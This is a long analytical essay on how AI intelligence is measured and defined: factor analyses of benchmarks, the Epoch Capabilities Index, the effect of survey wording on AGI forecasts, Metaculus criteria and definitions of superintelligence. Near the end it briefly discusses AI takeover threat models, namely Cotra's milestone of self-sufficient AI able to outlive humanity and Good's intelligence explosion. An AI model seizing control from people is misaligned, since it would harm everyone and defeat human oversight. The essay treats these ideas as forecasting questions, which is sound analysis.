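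Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any such cause. Suppose a mind consists of 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6. On ten such tests, the first component would account for 64% of the variance, which is more than psychologists usually find, even though this mind has no general ability. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

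If Thomson or the mutualists are right, *g* resembles a consumer price index, which gives real information about prices but does not cause them to rise. Such a summary is enough to justify saying that one person is more intelligent than another, but not to justify expecting a single improvement to a brain or a machine to raise every ability together.

### The general factor in machines

For machines, researchers treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 language models this way in 2023 and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models and found one dominant factor, which they preferred to call "artificial general achievement" because it seemed closer to acquired knowledge than to reasoning about new problems. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues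 used principal components to reduce benchmark scores to a few capability numbers, which they then used to predict how models would do on other tasks.

The newer studies are Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, a factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which covers 39 models but has complete data on the main benchmarks for only 19.

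| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 models | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | One dominant factor, 66% of variance |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 on | First component about half of variance, a weak second one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% of variance |
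| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component 90% of variance |

Most of these figures are higher than the human ones, which counts against the idea that machine abilities are unrelated. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component gives positive and fairly similar weights to graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and a set of games.

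The second component is smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. GPT-5 scores lowest, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls the component "Claudiness".

### Why do the scores correlate?

Among children aged 4 to 16, scores in reading, arithmetic and running correlate strongly because older children generally do better at all three. Release date plays a similar role for AI models. The invented scores below are for two models from 2023 and two from 2026.

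| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 20 | 30 |
| B (2023) | 30 | 20 |
| C (2026) | 80 | 90 |
| D (2026) | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, mathematics and law scores correlate at 0.95. Within either year the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. A single score can therefore summarize the difference between the 2023 and 2026 models, but choosing a model in 2026 requires looking at the two subjects separately.

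*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* divides its models into periods and repeats the analysis on four benchmarks. For eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance, so the general factor is not merely an effect of comparing old models with new ones. For models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the average correlation fell to 0.43 and the first component's share to 64%. The paper interprets this as a sign that models are specializing. But the last period contains only four models, and four points can vary in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. The drop is therefore weak evidence of specialization, and more data are needed.

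A language model's size can have the same effect as age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for the number of parameters in the model. Psychologists' methods do not account for this because people, unlike language models, do not differ in size by a factor of a thousand. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor was no longer necessary, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

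This weakens the case for a general ability but may not refute it. If making a model bigger improves nearly everything it does, its abilities are connected, which is roughly what a believer in a general ability would predict. The same is true of the objection that all language models learn from much the same text. Shared training data explain why the models have similar profiles, but not why a model that learns one kind of task better from those data usually learns others better too.

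Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world there is one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves a model at everything. In a "contingent" world the abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that do everything, so developers work on each ability separately and all the scores still go up. Benchmark results look about the same in both. Anthropic's models are slight evidence for the contingent world, since the company concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence for the contingent world. The actual world is probably somewhere between the two.

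The correlations also depend heavily on which machines are tested. All these studies use general-purpose language models. Adding AlphaFold, a chess engine and the software of a driverless car would weaken the correlations, because each is built for one task and does poorly at the others. The general factor describes the kind of system that companies now build, and the skeptic is right that it need not hold for every possible machine.

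### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a general factor and estimates each model's position on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which adapts the theory behind school examinations. The main difficulty is that benchmarks go out of date, so few old and new models have taken the same ones. Tests that challenged models in 2021 are trivial for today's models, and every 2021 model would have scored zero on today's tests.

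The solution is to estimate the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. If α is 1, a model 1 unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model 2 units above scores 88%.

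Suppose α is 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model C has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 4. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's scores on both benchmarks place them on the same scale, with C 4 units ahead. The formula also predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark and C about 98% on the easy one.

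Real scores are noisy and never fit exactly, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit best overall. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version gives each model a single estimate and a range of plausible values, and uses no information about release dates or computing power. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

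Benchmarks differ a good deal in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Without knowing a benchmark's slope, it is therefore hard to tell how much a model has improved when its score jumps.

The formula, which uses a single number for capability, accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. METR's time horizon, which is a different quantity from a benchmark score, provides an independent check. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, more than a single benchmark usually did.

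The index still cannot show that one model is "twice as capable" as another, because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 has 15% more points than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it would have 67% more if Epoch AI had anchored the two models at 30 and 50. Differences are more meaningful than ratios, and Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Someone whose chance of beating an opponent on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The objection is sound, because one could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the σ curve to match, and fit the data equally well. The order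 of the models would stay the same, so the ranking is better supported than the distances.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves would nearly double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for particular benchmarks more than other developers do.

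### Rating tasks by what they demand

Factor analysis infers abilities from whichever models and benchmarks are available. The *ADELE technical blog* gives this as the reason one study found three factors and another found only one. Tests can reveal the structure of intelligence only if they cover most of its relevant aspects, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people. Machines may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults.

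Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate each question on many demand scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A model's results on questions at each level show how high a demand it can usually meet on each scale. They predict whether the model will succeed on a new question by comparing that question's demands with the levels the model can usually meet.

Separate scales can predict results that an average would get wrong. In a hypothetical case, one model can handle knowledge demands up to level 5 and reasoning demands up to level 3, while another can handle knowledge up to level 2 and reasoning up to level 5. A question about drug interactions needs knowledge at level 4 and reasoning at level 2, so only the first model should answer it correctly. A logic puzzle needs reasoning at level 4 but no knowledge, so only the second model should solve it. An average over the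 two scales would put the first model ahead, 4 to 3.5, and would wrongly predict that it does better on the puzzle.

Another advantage is that a question's ratings do not depend on who has taken the test. A new family of models can change the results of a factor analysis, but a question that required level-4 reasoning last year still requires it. However, people have to write the scales, and any ability they overlook will be missing from every profile. The method also cannot be used to rank two models by overall intelligence unless one is at least as good on every scale, though skeptics would consider that an advantage.

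### How uneven are current models?

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Lee reports these values for two leading models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | General | Software engineering |
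|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 for mathematics. It ranks first overall but second to Fable 5.1 for software, so a programmer who chose by the general index would choose the weaker model for software. The gap between their scores would depend on the benchmark. If a benchmark's difficulty were halfway between the two models' software scores and its slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, Fable 5.1 would be expected to score 58% and Astra 42%. With WeirdML's slope, the expected scores would be 53% and 47%.

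These gaps are small compared with the pace of progress. Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by 6 points, while 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out a little over a year later. A single number is therefore a good guide to models released years apart, because the newer one will usually be better at nearly everything the benchmarks test, but it is a poor guide to the best models of any given month. It also hides differences in how fast fields improve. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the separate indices all rise at the same overall pace by construction, so they would not show whether mathematics had improved twice as fast as software engineering for years.

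The profile is much more uneven once it includes abilities that benchmarks rarely test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it read his published scholarship and used it to annotate the poems. But its first version of the course was accurate and joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model noticed none of the problems itself, but fixed each in minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He calls such a system "Jagged AGI", and admits that he cannot always tell a weakness in the model from a difference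 in taste.

Epoch AI found something similar when it gave models its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two of six models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. A later round included their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index.

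## How the definition changes a forecast

The models that lead Epoch AI's index still fall short of its standard for an employee, so anyone forecasting when AI will match people has to say which measure they mean. Many forecasts don't, and their dates differ widely. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That spring, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had put AGI, a lower bar, at 2050. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about technology, and some comes from wording. One survey has measured the effect of wording alone by asking similar people differently worded questions.

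### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the survey's two definitions of the point at which machines overtake people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both definitions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

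The survey assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A consistent respondent would give occupations the same date as tasks or an earlier one. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found the gap in the first survey, and called the two questions "logically similar".

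| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the date by about five times as many years.

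Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or, despite the instructions, may have pictured firms adopting the machines.

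The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the difference, because people would have to consider a collapse of science very likely for it to add decades to their forecasts. Asking people to name the last job to be automated seems a better explanation. The word "every" makes the date depend on the hardest case, and the occupations question made people think of a hard case before they answered. A survey could test this by asking about tasks after the same list of jobs.

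Even the 2047 figure combines quite different results from two question formats. Half the respondents gave the year in which they expected the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half gave the chance of it arriving within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

The forecast also depends on the statistical treatment. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers and found that the median respondent gave a 30% chance for tasks and 2% for occupations within the next 20 years. He then pooled the two questions and used medians instead of averages, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he is unsure that medians are better. He also found that the date for tasks has been reported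 far more widely than the date for occupations, so most people who have heard of the survey know only the earlier date.

### Other surveys, other thresholds

Changing a threshold can move a forecast by decades even when the same people answer. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could do 99% of them.

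The 2050 forecast came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's April and May survey. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it does not rise as people start working with AI.

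In most respects, this definition is easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply. It leaves out physical work, lets the machine fail a tenth of the tasks and allows it to be expensive. Yet the experts' date is three years later than the one for tasks in the 2023 survey. The superforecasters on the panel, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Wording therefore can't fully explain the difference between the surveys, which also asked different people.

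The 2050 figure also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panelists gave this a median chance of 80%. Someone who held both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. A footnote to the same results describes AGI differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

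At the early end, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among people who took its previous survey. The term has the same initials as the researchers' "high-level machine intelligence", but it means being better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Some of the 17 years between 2030 and 2047 must come from leaving physical work out of the definition, and some from the respondents, whom the project describes as having fairly aggressive timelines. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much each contributes.

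### What the Metaculus questions require

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a list of tests instead of a definition. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on each question.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
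| Knowledge and common sense | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average on exam questions in 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Technical skill | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Learning or acting | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, with a robot body |
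| Median date, autumn 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Middle range of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system must identify what is too big. In both questions, a single unified system must pass every test.

Ethan Mollick argued in February that AI had met three of the four weak criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different systems. A current model could presumably pass all three tests, though someone would have to show it. A trader in Manifold's prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Atari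 game and the requirement for a unified system.

The Turing test is disputed too. GPT-4.5 fooled judges in five-minute chats while playing a persona, but Metaculus's administrators read the criterion as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders can't check this for a model trained on much of the web, and it is hard to believe that any such model stays under the limit. A model that masters unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people do might well meet the Atari criterion, but somebody has to run the test under the stated conditions and publish the result.

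On the harder question, leading models have averaged above 90% on the exam questions, and the programming problems look easy by current standards. Whether the models also score at least 75% in every subject takes more checking. The main obstacles are the two-hour Turing test and the model car. Nobody seems to have demonstrated a system that can build the car, and a system that can't build it doesn't count as general AI, even if it can prove famous conjectures. The forecast date for "general AI" therefore depends largely on progress in robotic dexterity.

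The way the medians have moved fits this reading. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), the harder question, set criteria that looked remote at the time. Its median was October 2033 in the autumn of 2025 and has since come three years closer. The median for weakly general AI was August 2027 then, slipped to June 2028 on Metaculus at one point this year, and is now back to September 2027. AI improved greatly over those twelve months and this second date hardly changed, as one would expect if it depends on whether anyone runs a few old tests.

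A system that meets the listed criteria might still not convince people that it is AGI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that it is. However, only seven traders took part, and the market's creator decides the outcome by whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI.

### Forecasting something else

Some researchers prefer to forecast an event that matters in its own right, such as the automation of AI research. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on it with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, progress might accelerate enough to transform the economy, and this could happen long before a machine can drive a truck or build a model car. Others doubt that the effect would be that large, so METR and the Institute asked participants how much acceleration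 they expected in several hypothetical situations. The researchers in the 2023 survey were also split. Their median estimate was about an even chance that the argument for such a feedback loop is broadly correct.

Cotra proposes a much more demanding target in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence: a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings, mine the quartz, etch the chips and build the robots that do this work. She thinks this might happen within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten.

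She prefers this target because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She also thinks phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" lose people's attention, while everyone can picture a world of machines with no people in it. Her milestone depends partly on what companies choose to build, since a capable AI would still fail to meet it if only people maintained the power plants. She regards that as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and anyone who doesn't expect this disagrees with her about something substantial.

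A commenter on AI Impacts's announcement of the 2023 results makes the related complaint that AI could kill everyone without anybody first observing high-level machine intelligence or full automation, so dates for either are little help in predicting such a catastrophe. Cotra grants that even self-sufficiency isn't necessary for a takeover, since AI systems might control the world while people still did the physical work. She considered forecasting takeover directly but decided that what counts as takeover is too confusing.

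Her milestone is good for exposing disagreement but would be hard to use in a bet, because the obvious test requires everyone to be dead. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do some of it, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. A forecaster could instead predict something visible, such as the first chip factory to run for a year with no human staff on site, but that would be a smaller event.

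### The same beliefs, six years apart

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on what the best AI system will score on four abilities each year until 2037. Both say AGI arrives when the score reaches 90%, but Ana means the average of the four scores and Ben means the lowest. The scores are invented.

| Year | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Long-term memory | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 95 | 85 | 20 | 75 | 20 |
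| 2029 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| 2031 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 68 | **91** | 68 |
| 2033 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 78 | 94 | 78 |
| 2035 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 86 | 96 | 86 |
| 2037 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 93 | 98 | **93** |

Ana's date is 2031 and Ben's is 2037. They agree about every number in the table, so the gap doesn't mean that one is an optimist and the other a skeptic. Metaculus's rule for the exam questions, an average of 90% with a floor of 75%, would give 2033.

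Dev gives the same date as Ben, 2037. He uses Ana's rule but expects slower progress in everything except mathematics. He and Ben disagree about what AI will be able to do in almost every year until then, but a survey that collected only dates would not show this disagreement.

### Asking about the same events

Ana and Ben could discover that they agree by dropping the word "AGI" and each predicting the memory score for 2031, since both would say 68. If two people give the same answers about every observable event that either thinks relevant, they disagree only about the word. Evidence can settle any disagreement about the events themselves.

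Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people with very different timelines for human-level machine intelligence predicted events of 2025. Those who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores evidently don't separate the two groups well, because people can agree about the scores and still disagree about what they imply. The AI Futures Project reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

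Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts for 2026 by several groups, including his own. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two passed $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

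So people who were much too cautious about capability were roughly right about the economy. This suggests that the question worth debating is how capability turns into economic change, which includes Wiblin's unresolved question about clean and messy work. Two people with different dates for AGI could test their views on this by predicting, for example, the share of Remote Labor Index projects that AI will complete in 2028 and the growth of the American economy that year.

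The clearest factual error was in forecasts about mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, ten years longer than they expected it to take to wire a new house. Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers in the survey's next wave, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". They disagreed about what AI would achieve, not about the meaning of "intelligence", and events settled the disagreement in little over a year.

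The same technique can reveal disagreement between people who seem to agree. Cotra and others objected this winter when the writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She thinks many people who say AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast of self-sufficient machines absolutely crazy. They define AGI more loosely than she does and expect far less to happen.

### Moving the goalposts

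People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of rejecting tests of intelligence once machines pass them. For example, doubters decided that chess didn't require intelligence after a machine beat the world champion, and that the Turing test measured style after machines passed for human in conversation. If doubters reject every test that a machine passes, no result can prove them wrong, and their position makes no predictions.

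The doubters reply that the early tests were poor proxies. Passing a test is good evidence of a wider ability only as long as there is no practical way to pass without that ability. Chess seemed a reasonable sign of general intelligence until Deep Blue played it superbly and could do nothing else. A scientist would then drop the test, as with any instrument that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

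The reply works only if the definition has stayed the same. Someone who always defined AGI as a machine that could learn any job, and took the Turing test as a rough sign of it, can drop the test and keep the definition. Cotra's objection to Ball is of this kind. She says Opus 4.5 could not run a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. These points all bear on the definition she was discussing. Someone who once defined intelligence as passing the test, and now also requires a robot, has changed the definition and should admit it.

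*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a similar episode from 2023, when a research team said it saw "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, and no rule existed for deciding. The paper also notes that companies and others with an interest in the answer have supplied meanings for the term after the fact, so the standard can become easier to meet as well as harder. Cotra says the term "practically begs to be watered down" and tries to avoid it.

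Both sides could avoid the charge of inventing excuses afterward by saying beforehand what would change their minds. ARC Prize did half of this when it announced, before any model did well at its games, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That protects it from the charge, but it did not name a result that *would* prove AGI, so it is still unclear when anyone should concede.

### What a checkable question needs

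A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten found that his estimate for a contest question about an AI-created song reaching the top 20 ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the judging criteria. The short, apparently clear question could cover a song with human lyrics and an AI voice, or one with a human singer and a few AI loops in the background.

The question therefore has to specify the system, including whether several programs can work together, which tools they can use, how much they can spend, and whether people can help. It also has to define the comparison with humans, as the expert panel did by choosing the 90th percentile and 2025 performance. And it should specify whether the event happens when something becomes feasible or when people use it, since the 2023 survey's instructions on this point may not have been enough.

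A forecast question that names a benchmark also has to specify which problems count, or the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but that was on one quarter's set of problems, and the set keeps changing. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

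Someone must also be able to run the test and see the result. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, and checking the limit on SAT exams in the training data requires records that companies keep private. The expert panel avoids such problems by letting a majority of its own members decide whether AGI exists. That guarantees an answer, but it means panelists are predicting one another's opinions. The institute had to correct an earlier report that presented this kind of forecast as the probability of the event itself.

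Testing a question on people before publishing it catches many of these faults. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says its researchers had test respondents explain aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey. The gap between tasks and occupations remained despite this testing, so it is also worth asking two versions of any important question.

One question that meets these conditions is: "By December 31, 2030, will a single AI system on sale to the public complete at least half of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index as of 2026, as judged by the index's human evaluators, without human help and for no more than the freelancers charged? If nobody has run the test by then, the question is void." This question leaves out plumbing, teaching and every job that involves dealing with a client, and nobody would call the system AGI based on a yes alone. A forecaster who cares about those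 jobs needs a separate question for each, and Ana and Ben could answer all of them without first agreeing on a definition.

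## How the definition changes claims about superintelligence

Forecasting questions about superintelligence are hard to write. Evaluators can compare a machine's work with a freelancer's, but there is no human baseline for work that no human can do. Most claims about superintelligence therefore rest on argument, and an argument can fail if "intelligence" changes meaning between steps.

### Far beyond the best human

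In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He agreed with critics that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but he guessed that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

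The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a slightly lower standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he lists are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every mental domain that matters. Wilks (2019) quotes a similar definition by Bostrom and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

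All of these definitions give a property and a rough threshold, but no way to measure "far", "much" or "greatly". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tries to be more specific. His superintelligence, which he calls AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is no easier to check than the other definitions, because it compares two distances, and no existing scale of intelligence has reliable distances even between language models.

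### Would many fast copies count?

A company that had one human-level system could copy it and run the copies on fast hardware. Whether the result would be a superintelligence depends on which form of superintelligence one means. Bostrom distinguishes three in his 2014 book, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

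Suppose the company runs a million copies of a competent engineer, each a hundred times as fast as the original.

| Definition | Do the copies count? |
|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Only if they far surpass the cleverest individual at every intellectual activity |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (1998) | Not if they work like a company; perhaps if they act as one intellect |
| Speed superintelligence | Yes, and so does a single copy |
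| Collective superintelligence | Yes, if they coordinate well enough |
| Quality superintelligence | No, unless working together lets them do what no human could |
| Chalmers's AI++ | Not for their speed, which he treats as separate from intelligence |

In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The second reason is weaker for the million copies, since one of them could very quickly answer on behalf of the rest.

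Greater speed and greater numbers also have different effects, because some work has to happen in sequence. If a project needs 100 hours of work, 10 of them sequential, one worker at ten times normal speed finishes in 10 hours. Ten workers at normal speed need at least 19 hours, and a thousand need slightly more than 10, not counting the time they spend talking to one another. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online, where ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

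It is less clear whether enough speed and numbers can replace quality. A commenter on the guide observes that there may be a thousand times as many composers today as in the Vienna of Mozart and Beethoven, but not a thousand Mozarts. He blames the way people organize and recognize work. Others reply that earlier generations took the easy discoveries, and a researcher who worked on graphene says each publishable experiment was far more complicated than the one before. Both explanations fit the history, so the history is a poor guide to what a million tireless engineers would achieve.

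Bostrom answers that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually create the others. On that view, the million copies could at least build a quality superintelligence eventually. This assumes that enough ordinary engineering can produce such a machine, which is what the argument for an intelligence explosion is meant to establish.

### The intelligence explosion

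Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

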